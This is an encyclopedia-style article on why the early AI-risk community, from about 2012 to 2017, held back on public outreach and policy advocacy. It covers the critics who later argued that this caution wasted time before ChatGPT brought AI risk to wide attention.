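# "Don't poison the well": early caution about AI-risk outreach and its critics

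## What the advice was and how it shaped the early field

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a global catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. From the early 2010s until about 2017, influential people among the few who worked on it advised caution in discussing it with outsiders. They worried that a clumsy first presentation would make an audience distrust the whole subject and ignore better arguments later. "Poisoning the well" here refers to this worry, not to the debating fallacy of the same name. Critics have since charged that the caution wasted years.

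The early field was tiny. Around 2012 its main institutions were the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom; and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which was just starting at Cambridge. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of the essays of MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. As late as mid-2014, according to Nate Soares in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), fewer than five people worked full-time on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

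The early field was so small that a view shared by a dozen people was close to being a policy. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, became an early source of money and staff, and the two groups overlapped. In October 2013, for example, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two young Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic). MIRI (2014) introduced the visitors as "three additional members of the effective altruism community". According to the transcript MIRI released, Karnofsky began by admitting that the three of them often complained to each other about MIRI's bad strategy. Three years after the meeting, Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out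 of GiveWell, made AI risk one of its priorities.

### The advice, and other reasons for saying little

The advice was to avoid presenting AI risk to an audience, or asking it for particular measures, until you had a case and requests that would stand up to its scrutiny, because a bad first attempt is hard to undo. What counted as a bad attempt depended on the audience. AI researchers might dismiss the speaker as a crank, policymakers might pass the wrong law, and the general public might panic or laugh.

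People also kept quiet for reasons other than fear of making a bad first impression. They might have information that is dangerous even when correctly understood, think outreach costs more than it brings in, or prefer to leave it to someone with more prestige. These motives would lead to different reactions if a stranger offered to run and pay for a large publicity campaign about AI risk. Someone who thinks outreach is poor value would not object, since the money isn't hers. Someone who defers to prestige would ask which university the stranger comes from, and someone worried about dangerous information would want to check what the campaign reveals. Only someone who fears poisoning the well would have a reason to stop an amateurish campaign that reveals no secrets and costs the field nothing.

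In practice, the same person could have several of these motives at once. But readers of the documents of the time need to distinguish them, because some of the best-known examples of early reticence were motivated by cost and prestige.

Some people did worry about reputation. In a 2010 LessWrong post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a critic questioned the Singularity Institute's effect on the credibility of the cause. In February 2014 the critic added a note saying that the concerns had been legitimate but rested on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute, mattered less than the post had implied, and no longer applied to MIRI. Others in the same circle feared that silly headlines would make computer scientists resistant to the serious ideas behind them.

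### MIRI cuts its outreach

In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach. Outreach had been one of its main activities, especially through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Singularity University had just taken over. MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for the change, neither of which concerned backlash. It was unclear whether further outreach would add much value, and FHI and CSER, which had more prestige than MIRI, were now doing their own.

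The effort went into mathematics instead, partly as a way to reach researchers without first having to convince them about AI risk. MIRI explained that strategic work on AI risk had attracted little interest from academics because it was speculative and rested on assumptions that few of them shared. Any mathematician with the right background could work on a clearly stated mathematical problem without sharing those assumptions or thinking the problem important for the world. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for example, commented on a draft of one MIRI result within hours of its posting.

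Yudkowsky had a more basic reason for not spending his time on persuasion. At the October 2013 meeting he said that he had never had much hope of handing some AI project, decades later, a set of results that would make its system safe. He wanted to gather people who would do research rather than influence others. Steinhardt pointed out a drawback of this view. If safety has to be built in from the start, he argued, there is less technical work to do but much more outreach, since someone has to persuade the builders at that point.

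The results of the year's outreach seemed to support MIRI's view. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser distinguished direct outreach, which tells people about the problem of controlling superintelligence, from indirect outreach, which spreads ideas such as effective altruism or applied rationality that make the problem easier to grasp later. He recalled that general talks at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller technology firms had each drawn between 15 and 40 people, and he had no specific evidence that they did any good beyond keeping MIRI in touch with its existing supporters. A talk to about 50 people at the Effective Altruism Summit did bring in donations. Muehlhauser attributed the difference to "inferential distance", the number of steps in an argument between what a listener already believes and the conclusion. Indirect outreach seemed to work better. When he asked new donors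 and researchers how they had first come across MIRI, the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky was publishing online in instalments. MIRI had given away more than 2,500 paperbacks of its opening chapters.

One detail in that review is strong evidence against the idea that MIRI's decision came from fear of publicity. In 2013, MIRI held two events in the Bay Area, one for its relaunch under the new name and one for *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's popular book on AI risk. It invited several major journalists to each, and Muehlhauser listed the lack of any resulting major stories as a failing.

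He gave a similar explanation on LessWrong, in a thread called *MIRI strategy*, where a user had asked why MIRI did not write a pamphlet or make a video to persuade large numbers of people. He replied that MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet and it accomplished nothing. His rough guess was that a charity that builds wells in Africa might need 1,000 pamphlets to find five useful supporters, and MIRI would need 100,000. He was objecting that pamphlets were inefficient, while another commenter raised the worry about backlash, warning that winning over people in Greenpeace might tie the cause to Luddism.

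Reputation may have played a part. Anyone who believes that a message carries further from Oxford must at least suspect that it carries less far, or does some harm, when it comes from a small nonprofit with "Singularity" in its old name. And an organisation that raises money from the public has little reason to publish its doubts about how it comes across. Still, the stated reasons and the behaviour both point to cost and comparative advantage.

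A year later, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) said that MIRI would cut outreach further and leave most of it to FHI, CSER, Barrat, the new Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The reason it gave was that these others were succeeding. AI researchers had begun to ask what they and their students could do about the problem, and MIRI wanted to have a technical agenda ready for them. Around 2016, MIRI estimated that it spent about six hours on research for every hour on outreach. By then the absolute amount of outreach was probably growing, and more of it consisted of conversations with AI groups about possible collaborations.

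### A closed meeting and a public letter

The clearest dated case of limiting press access is the conference FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. The founders of the AI company DeepMind came, as did Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and the presidents of two leading AI societies. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records that the organisers admitted no media and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. According to a LessWrong notice, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, they made the event public only after it was over. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the conference "genuinely secretive" and noted that FLI had been planning it for at least six months.

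FLI said it closed the meeting to allow candid discussion, which is a common reason for closing a meeting. The organisers clearly did not want silence, because within days they published an open letter and a list of research priorities. But they cared a great deal about how the subject reached the public. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped with the letter, told Popular Science that the popular press always went for the extreme angle of superintelligence taking over, and that part of the aim was to show that this was not a big worry for most researchers. CNET and the BBC ran alarming headlines anyway. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was dismayed because the letter was supposed to present AI researchers as responsible people.

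The headlines did not visibly put off the people who had attended the meeting, whatever their effect on the general public. Musk gave $10 million for research grants that same month, of which $1.5 million went to Bostrom for a new strategic research centre and $300,000 to MIRI. Soares had flown in expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous, but wrote in the July 2015 review that he found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that there was work to do. The meeting is the best evidence that choosing the audience and setting carefully could help, though it cannot show that an open meeting would have failed.

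The field as a whole did not stay quiet about AI risk, either. Those who favored caution could advise one another, but they had no means of restraining Stephen Hawking or Musk. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a machine-learning researcher, recounts the sequence of events. Russell raised the subject on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013. In April 2014 he, Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark published an article on it for general readers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and in October Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Policymakers heard about it too. MIRI reported that by mid-2015 Soares and Russell had spoken on a panel at a Washington think tank, and that talks were under way with the National Science Foundation about funding.

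### Carrick Flynn's advice to wait

By 2017 the question had moved from whether to talk about AI risk to whether to ask governments for anything. In August of that year, Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the "predominant view" among people working on AI safety was that only research was useful for now and even outreach to elites should wait. He was not persuaded that public outreach would do harm, so he had no stake in exaggerating the agreement against him. The first reason people gave him was that nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, so nobody could say what a law should require.

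The fullest statement of the position came a month later in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017), which Carrick Flynn wrote in a private capacity for effective altruists who wanted to work in the area. Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and was now project manager of its AI strategy programme. Twelve people, including Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, commented on drafts, though Flynn stressed that their comments should not be taken as endorsement.

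Flynn argued that before anyone could say which policies were good, someone had to clarify tangled questions such as whether one country or company would lead or many, how arms races start, and how open research should be. He used the term "disentanglement research" for clarifying concepts and questions in an area without settled methods. He thought few people had the talent for it and nobody knew how to spot them in advance, and he admitted that he had tried it himself and failed. Until more of it was done, ordinary researchers would have few well-defined questions to answer, and without their answers lobbyists and officials would have no sound policies to promote. He compared the people who depended on this work to framers on a building site who have to wait for the foundation.

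Flynn reported "a wide consensus in the community" that, apart from a few robust recommendations, it was important not to act or propose concrete policy prematurely. He said the right answers were still unclear on questions such as looser or tighter intellectual property law for machine learning, a national AI lab, strict liability for accidents, and autonomous weapons. He argued that acting on best guesses could do lasting damage, because it is hard to pass a law that is the opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He concluded that the community should wait until the overall picture was clear and then push for policy.

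The few exceptions appeared in an endnote. Governments could fund safety research, commit to a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. Flynn tentatively added joint research projects between governments in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, a colleague at FHI, objected even to that, because he thought big new projects might leak information and politicise the issue too early.

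Flynn was mostly afraid that the audience would listen and then do the wrong thing for a long time, whereas the poisoned-well worry is that it would stop listening. Both fears assume that early mistakes are hard to reverse, and both are reasons for patience, but they require different evidence. Public ridicule of AI risk would support the poisoned-well worry but have no bearing on Flynn's. Flynn mentions publicity itself only in another endnote, where he says he has heard "minimally plausible" arguments that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad. He called these arguments tentative and weak, and found them counter-intuitive.

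One commenter argued that path dependence was also a reason to engage in policymaking early. People who show up early gain influence, he wrote, and if AI strategists decline to recommend anything, less careful people will do so and keep the standing they earn. Flynn's post is now marked "No longer endorsed" under its title.

### What it meant for someone looking for a job

In 2014, MIRI described itself as the only place where a mathematician could get a full-time job working on the technical problem. The year before, it had said it might or might not hire new researchers, because it was short of money and workshops at about $5,000 each seemed a cheaper way to find out what produced results. By July 2015, after the Puerto Rico conference, it had a research team of three, two more people due to start, and a summer programme to find others. This growth followed money and interest, and other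 people's outreach had helped bring in both.

In autumn 2017, Flynn told readers with degrees in law or politics that they were wanted, but that a large majority of them, even the extremely talented, would find no way to contribute directly in the near term. He described the work of carrying out policy, including lobbying, political communication and drafting rules, as "mostly stalled". FHI was recruiting for macrostrategy roles until the end of September, and wanted people with a record in disentanglement research or with particular expertise, such as Chinese politics, international relations or forecasting. It also had four operations jobs to fill within months, which Flynn recommended warmly. He had started in operations himself about two years earlier, on a three-week contract as an office manager.

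Everyone else was to prepare by going to graduate school, doing internships and staying in touch with the effective altruism community. Above all, they were to seek positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, even where the odds of getting one were low. Flynn thought a "massive, sophisticated mobilization" might one day become necessary within a very narrow window, and he wanted people in place by then.

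The standard careers guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, took a similar line. Brundage wrote it in June 2017 for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice. He judged that research would probably create more long-term value than advocacy for the moment, "given the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote", though advocacy might eventually become critical. The updated version of his "nearly comprehensive" list of places to do long-term policy research names nine organisations, and he recommended only certain teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, such as safety and policy. Yet Brundage was in more of a hurry than Flynn. He thought the questions were urgent partly because some would be easier to settle before views and interests had locked in, which made the difficulty of reversing early decisions a reason to do the research soon.

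It is hard to say how much of this shortage of jobs was due to caution. Flynn blamed the difficulty of the research and a lack of managers and administrators, and a field with nine possible employers would have turned most applicants away whatever its approach to outreach. But the advice did steer willing people who couldn't get these jobs away from advocacy and towards getting degrees, taking government posts and waiting a long time for instructions.

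## The argument that early publicity could do lasting harm

The case for holding back rests on four claims:

1. Journalists and others will often distort early publicity about AI risk.
2. The distortion will turn AI researchers hostile or lead to bad regulation.
3. The damage will last for years.
4. Waiting costs little.

The claims depend on each other. Even a lasting backlash is no reason to wait if waiting forfeits most of the good that could have been done. A silly headline does no harm if nobody acts on it. People in and around effective altruism argued for the claims separately, mostly between 2013 and 2017, and several of them published evidence against their own concerns alongside their arguments.

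### Distorted coverage

The most general account of why coverage goes wrong came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, ranked ways of communicating by how much of an idea's detail they preserve. Long conversations and multi-day conferences preserve most of it, while political rows on Twitter preserve almost none. Vaughan's example was "earning to give", the idea of taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The philosophy paper on it ran to 15 pages and considered questions such as whether somebody else would have done the job anyway, whereas one newspaper headline was "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

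Vaughan conceded that the newspapers probably reached many orders of magnitude more people than the paper did, and that the idea's promoters had accepted some distortion in exchange. So coverage may be worth seeking even if it is crude. The later *Revisiting EA's media policy* criticized effective altruists for adopting their cautious media practices too quickly, without discussing the trade-offs.

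By then there were examples from AI risk too, such as the alarming headlines that followed FLI's carefully worded open letter in January 2015. This is the easiest of the four claims to support, but the distortion matters only if it leads to something worse.

### Hostile researchers and bad laws

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy was making the subject a priority, and warned that it would be easy to do harm. He thought efforts to raise the profile of AI risk could lead to crude or inaccurate media stories, which would make governments more likely to regulate too early or in the wrong way. Many AI researchers who oppose such regulation could then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. Karnofsky believed that such efforts had already contributed "to some degree" to bad coverage.

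He thought that regulating the AI of 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse, because the systems posed few risks and did a lot of good, and because rules might drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people he funded to think about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible. Still, he thought premature regulation was already "a live risk", so he was interested in funding institutions that could explain credibly whether and when governments should step in, even if for the foreseeable future they only argued against intervention.

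Karnofsky's own enquiries gave little support to the fear that researchers would be hostile. More than a year after Musk had talked about "summoning the demon", Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations over a couple of months with AI and machine-learning researchers it did not already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics. Of these, 25 had taken place, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, and those who had views seemed generally supportive of his.

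There are reasons to discount the result. A few high-profile researchers who Karnofsky thought might be very sceptical declined to talk, and those who did talk had some reason to be polite to a foundation about to make grants in their field. Karnofsky also expected researchers to turn hostile because of regulation, and there had been no regulation yet. The conversations do count against the simpler fear that silly headlines alone would put most AI researchers off the subject.

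People working in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, feared a repeat of the public backlash against genetically modified food. Rip (2006), in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, treated this fear as a folk theory, a pattern that insiders had generalised from a past case. According to Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, Rip thought that they attributed far more fear to the public than empirical studies found. His most telling example was a widespread worry that a film of Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* would set off a major backlash. This fear of public fear was called "nanophobia-phobia". People working on AI risk could have made the same mistake.

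### Believing only that AI is powerful

Seven years later, in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), Karnofsky worried that an audience might believe only part of what it hears. He imagines someone trying to convince a friend that building AI incautiously could be dangerous. The friend won't care unless AI could also be very powerful, so the person begins with that. But that part is easier to understand, and the friend sets out to make sure that the right people or countries build powerful AI first.

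Karnofsky called this the "competition" frame, which focuses on who builds powerful AI, as opposed to the "caution" frame, which focuses on whether a race will make everyone lose. He wrote that he had seen something like the story happen in "multiple significant instances" but that he shouldn't give specifics, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He was most worried about people in and around governments, especially in national security.

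Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) had already recounted a friend's warning that if the idea of an AI arms race became too widely known, governments might take it seriously and start one sooner. It also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. They generally agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. The essay still judged open discussion "not too risky" because popular films had already spread the idea of super-powerful AI, governments could not develop ways to verify limits on a technology without knowing what it was, and they were less likely to panic with decades of warning.

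This harm is the opposite of a poisoned well and calls for a different remedy. Karnofsky wanted people to explain more, especially how an AI might turn on whoever built it, because that danger gives nobody a reason to build one first. He still favoured raising awareness because he thought that without it, dangerous AI might arrive later but almost nobody would be working on the risks, which seemed worse on balance. He compromised when promoting his own essays on the subject, accepting podcast invitations but not seeking them.

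However, more explanation may not be enough. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), henryaj points out that effective altruists who were already worried about AI, including Amodei, helped scale up language models, but admits that this might have happened without them.

### How long the damage lasts

Flynn observes that it is hard to reverse a law you have just lobbied for, which is a reason to expect lasting damage in policy. Damage to reputations may be less lasting, because people forget. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents a simple model of a social movement in which the results depend heavily on whether people forget.

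Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will eventually level off at a million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people but put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. At the movement's current size, the stunt gains more people than it loses, because 1% of 10,000 is only 100. It also puts growth a month ahead, so the 990,000 members still to come each join a month earlier, which adds about 82,500 person-years of work. But once growth stops, the movement is 10,000 people smaller than it would have been. Over the next twenty years it loses 200,000 person-years, more than twice what it gained.

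On these numbers, the loss would have to last at full size for about eight years to outweigh the gain, so the stunt does more good than harm if people get over it sooner. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that shifts in opinion may fade, and a rough spreadsheet suggested that allowing for this would cut the value of improving people's opinions by a factor of four. He also assumed that a movement grows mainly through its own members. If something external drives growth, such as the uptake of a new technology, recruiting people early matters much less, but changing how the public eventually sees the movement could still matter a lot. AI is plausibly such a case, which strengthens the argument for caution, because publicity gains little if people will hear about AI anyway.

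The historical evidence includes *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), which Muehlhauser wrote after moving from MIRI to Open Philanthropy. He chose the cases partly because they resembled AI-risk research as it looked in mid-2016. Two of the fields had grown very slowly, and opponents of mass campaigning about AI have recently taken up those two cases again.

One was cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and companies had since preserved only about 250 people. The other was molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build things by bonding atoms precisely. Drexler's supporters had promoted it since the mid-1980s without attracting much funding or scientific attention. When the US government set up a large nanotechnology programme, it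 mostly excluded him and funded more feasible chemistry and materials science.

In both cases the advocates wrote for a broad popular audience before they had done much technical work. They got plenty of media attention, which irritated scientists in the neighbouring fields, cryobiology and chemistry. Some of these scientists also suspected, wrongly, that the attention had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by dismissing the fields they could most naturally have recruited from. The scientists responded with what sociologists call boundary work, efforts to mark a group as outsiders and keep it out. According to a history by a cryonicist, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed the bylaws of professional societies to block new members associated with cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of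 suitable storage vessels. They also urged California's Board of Funeral Directors and Embalmers to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down.

Muehlhauser described his account as rough impressions from a quick look, and wrote that it was unclear whether the early publicity and the quarrels had made much difference to either field. He allowed that the cryonicist might be biased, and that doubts about whether revival and molecular assemblers are possible might entirely explain why the fields stayed small.

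Jones (2011), a physicist who worked in nanotechnology, gives a similar account of Drexler in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* He credits Drexler's writing with making the word "nanotechnology" widely known and describes mainstream scientists' growing distrust of him. Drexler had also coined the phrase "grey goo" for self-replicating devices that consume the biosphere. Jones writes that fears of this kind gave mainstream scientists a strong stimulus to argue in public that Drexler's version of the technology was impossible. The worry for AI outreach is that publicity about a catastrophic risk could likewise give experts a motive to deny that the technology is possible.

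In 2003 the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published a debate between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) argues that both men used the debate for boundary work, but that such publications also helped turn a complex set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions.

Yet nanotechnology as a whole did very well. Jones calls it a dominant theme of science policy for a decade, and many older fields, from colloid chemistry to semiconductor physics, adopted the name when it brought funding. Drexler may have lost control of the subject because of publicity, but the publicity did not make governments or scientists avoid the term.

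Muehlhauser's other cases also show that a movement can offend a neighbouring field and still succeed. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers and theologians took over much of medical ethics from American doctors, which annoyed many of them. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 about 84% of schools did. The newcomers succeeded largely because the medical profession had neglected the subject, whereas cryonicists were making claims about a science that cryobiologists already practised. Neoliberalism also succeeded despite early popular writing. *Reader's Digest* published an abridged version of Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* in 1945, decades before the movement's political victories, though Hayek's strategy focused on academics and other intellectuals, and wealthy businesses had reasons to help.

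There is some evidence that early publicity can help start a long quarrel with neighbouring scientists, but it comes from two fields with doubtful central claims, so it only weakly supports a general rule. The cases are more useful as evidence about the order in which to do things. In this they are consistent with Cotton-Barratt's view that a shortage of credible work on existential risk limited interest in it. On that view, the best way to build the movement was to do such work and explain its value.

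### What waiting costs

Even weak evidence of lasting damage would justify waiting if waiting did no harm. The usual argument that it does little harm appeals to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Schubert and Garfinkel, in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), gave the example of white cloth, which can be dyed black at any time but is much harder to make white again. They were writing about whether the effective altruism movement should grow large, become openly political or relax its standards of honesty, and did not discuss AI outreach. The reasoning carries over easily, though, because people who wait can still speak later, but can't take back what they say.

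They defined the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of reversing it, and they listed conditions where reversibility matters little. If the new strategy is much better than the old one, it may be worth adopting even if you can never go back. Keeping options open is worth little if the best opportunities are fleeting. And the ability to change your mind is useless if you can't learn more about which strategy is better.

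Schubert and Garfinkel also showed why a movement may not be able to keep an option open for long. If it can take a hard-to-reverse step at any time, and the chance that it does so never falls below some minimum, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. For example, if there is a 5% chance each year that somebody launches a big publicity campaign about AI risk, somebody will more likely than not have launched one within 14 years. People who favor caution can decide only whether to speak publicly before that happens.

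MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, replied to people who used the argument too freely, including about public discussion that might make the community "seem wacky". Reversibility is a matter of degree. Politicians may lose interest in an issue once you stop raising it, or they might have noticed it a few years later without you, and in both cases the effects of your mistake fade. Delay also has drawbacks, because it leaves fewer years to work on the problem and may miss the one moment when a policy could pass. Delay can be better than acting now only if you expect to know more later or expect conditions to improve. MichaelA thought that people usually learn more with time, but that conditions probably get worse more often than better.

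An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that successful outreach is worth 100 and a backlash costs 100. Speaking now carries a 30% risk of backlash, so it is worth 70 − 30 = 40. Waiting cuts the risk to 10% but loses a share *c* of the benefit, so it is worth 90(1 − *c*) − 10. Waiting is better only if *c* is below about 44%. Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a good deal:

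| Assumption | Waiting is the best choice if *c* is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 44% |
| The backlash fades, and costs 50 | 33% |
| Waiting cuts the risk only to 20% | 25% |
| Waiting does not cut the risk | never |
| A backlash costs 300 | 67% (above this, it is best never to speak) |

*c* depends mostly on when you expect transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Suppose the benefit of outreach is proportional to the years left before such AI arrives. A ten-year wait then loses half the benefit if transformative AI is 20 years away, and a fifth if it is 50 years away. With the original numbers, waiting ten years makes sense only if transformative AI is more than about 22 years away.

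In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but thought it could also plausibly be more than a century away. If there is a 10% chance that it arrives in 20 years and a 90% chance that it arrives in 50, *c* is 23%, and waiting is clearly better. Someone sure in 2016 that it would arrive within 15 years would have put *c* at two-thirds or more, and should have spoken at once. Two people who agreed about journalists, researchers and the danger of a backlash could therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they expected transformative AI at different times.

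However, the average probably makes waiting look better than it is. Early outreach does the most good if AI arrives soon, because if AI arrives late, other people will have time to notice the risks for themselves. A ten-year wait would also do the most harm if AI arrives soon. Moreover, Karnofsky's 10% was a minimum, and he thought that a philanthropist should treat a 20-year horizon as urgent.

How much is lost by waiting also depends on what the audience is being asked to do. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that people see the distant future less clearly, so specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He thought early work was more valuable for building a movement, where an early hour "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" of later work, though he warned that growing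 too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. A ten-year delay might therefore matter little when asking policymakers for a particular law, but could lose most of the benefit of interesting young AI researchers in the problem.

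## The argument that caution cost valuable time

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, newspapers and governments took up AI risk within months. Some people who had followed the field for years said it had wasted the time before then. Some thought it could have persuaded many people earlier, while others thought it should at least have had arguments, spokespeople and policy proposals ready for when people wanted them. Critics also complained that the field preferred technical research and private influence to public argument, and that it spoke so guardedly that the danger sounded minor. These complaints need different evidence, because the field could have had excellent proposals ready by 2023 without having persuaded anybody beforehand.

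### Unprepared for attention

In mid-2023, someone who had read LessWrong for at least ten years posted *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* The poster asked "Why were there no battle plans in the basement of the pentagon" for the day AI risk became a public issue. The poster imagined a different 2010s, in which part of the community prepared media training, answers to common objections and explanations for every level of education, and built contacts in politics. Twenty years, the poster argued, was also long enough to train a generation of people and place them in government.

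The complaint was narrow. The poster thought the community had clearly made a great effort to reach experts in neighbouring fields, and did not think it should have campaigned before the subject was culturally relevant. In 2017, Flynn had also recommended something like the plan for government posts, and some people had carried it out. One person who replied had spent about a year and a half in Washington, knew 10 to 20 people there who worked on AI policy full-time or mainly for its sake, and had met perhaps 100 more. Most had started before 2022, had ordinary jobs in think tanks or government, and spent little time on LessWrong.

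It is less clear that these people knew what to ask for when opinion shifted. A researcher at an industry lab wrote that he had long expected AI risk to go mainstream, but assumed the community's requests would grow bolder gradually as more people were persuaded. He said he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance if he had foreseen how sudden the change would be.

Another commenter replied that such plans would have become outdated every couple of years, because nobody knew which policies to request or which arguments to counter. This is a good reason not to have drafted bills in 2015, but a weaker reason not to have written accessible books. A commenter who was writing such a book thought that a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten books about AI and other catastrophic risks. Musk alone had given $10 million for research in 2015,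 so the money for a few books existed by then.

### Caution or a shortage of people

The replies also disagreed about why so little was ready. One commenter, who had worked at FHI, recalled a discussion there around 2019 of the growing hostility between researchers concerned with AI's present harms and those concerned with catastrophe. He expected the quarrel to get much worse once AI worries went mainstream. He proposed remedies such as visiting each other's conferences and writing papers in the other camp's terms, but nobody had time to work on them.

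FHI had also begun a project to test ways of talking to the public about existential risk and other sensitive topics. It went nowhere because "there just weren't any people". By his account, FHI had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of a junior employee's time. This case helps separate the effects of understaffing from those of caution, because someone afraid of a bad first impression should want a project to find messages that hold up in public.

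He did not think FHI had chosen badly, either. He credited *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that the philosopher Toby Ord was writing at the time, with giving some people at the United Nations a sensible picture of the problem.

Other commenters blamed the community for discouraging outreach. The organiser of a volunteer project that explains AI safety online wrote that the community's thinkers had little faith in public debate and were sometimes "actively discouraging most do-ers from trying broad outreach". The most specific example was a 2022 contest for short arguments about AI risk. One of the people behind it said that it had been very controversial on LessWrong because it seemed too much like political advocacy. He said the site's norms had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to do advocacy, but he thought they were fair for research.

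Disapproval of outreach deterred some people, though it did not necessarily come from fear of a backlash. Many LessWrong users disliked mass persuasion for what it might do to their own thinking. Disapproval did not stop Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He became convinced in 2022 that a flood of interest was coming, partly because he had met well-connected people at a party who were growing anxious about AI. He moved much of his time from technical work to outreach. His group ran an argument-writing competition, he started work on a textbook and an overview of catastrophic risks, and he held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. His example complicates both sides' arguments, because it suggests that anyone who saw the need could act without the community's permission and that much preparation was possible with modest resources.

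The caution was partly due to a wrong forecast. Several commenters recalled that people had once expected a small group, or one bright programmer in a basement, to build a general AI that would quickly grow beyond anyone's control. Voters and regulators would then have had little time to act. The poster had not known about this expectation and conceded that public policy made little sense "if basement guy is the primary actor". But this was a weaker excuse by 2017, when Brundage was already directing readers of his careers guide to DeepMind and OpenAI.

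### Whether anyone would have listened

The claim that caution wasted chances to persuade people is bolder, because it assumes that people would have listened. *The social alignment problem*, another LessWrong post, said that "Real Talking To The Public has never been tried", and accused the community of assuming that outreach was hopeless before making a serious effort. A critic quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* said that "The correct move was activism" and recommended learning from climate activists, whose method he summarised as "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

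The closest thing to evidence from the time is *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published it three weeks after ChatGPT's release and drew mostly on earlier experience. "Convincing people doesn't seem that hard", she wrote. She could not remember having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including many Uber drivers before the pandemic and a makeup artist who ranted to her at length about the dangers. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher already put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%. Grace suspected that the sceptics who could not be persuaded were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI-risk community, especially on Twitter, which would have made the community too pessimistic about everyone else.

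Grace said that she was not confident about this and that the people who agreed with her did not seem to consider AI the world's most pressing problem. That is a serious gap, because a politician who takes up AI risk has to spend time that voters want spent on something else, while a driver gives up nothing by agreeing with a passenger. One person replying to the 2023 post pointed out that for 15 years the economy and health care had mattered far more to the average person, and nothing had suggested that this would change as suddenly as it did.

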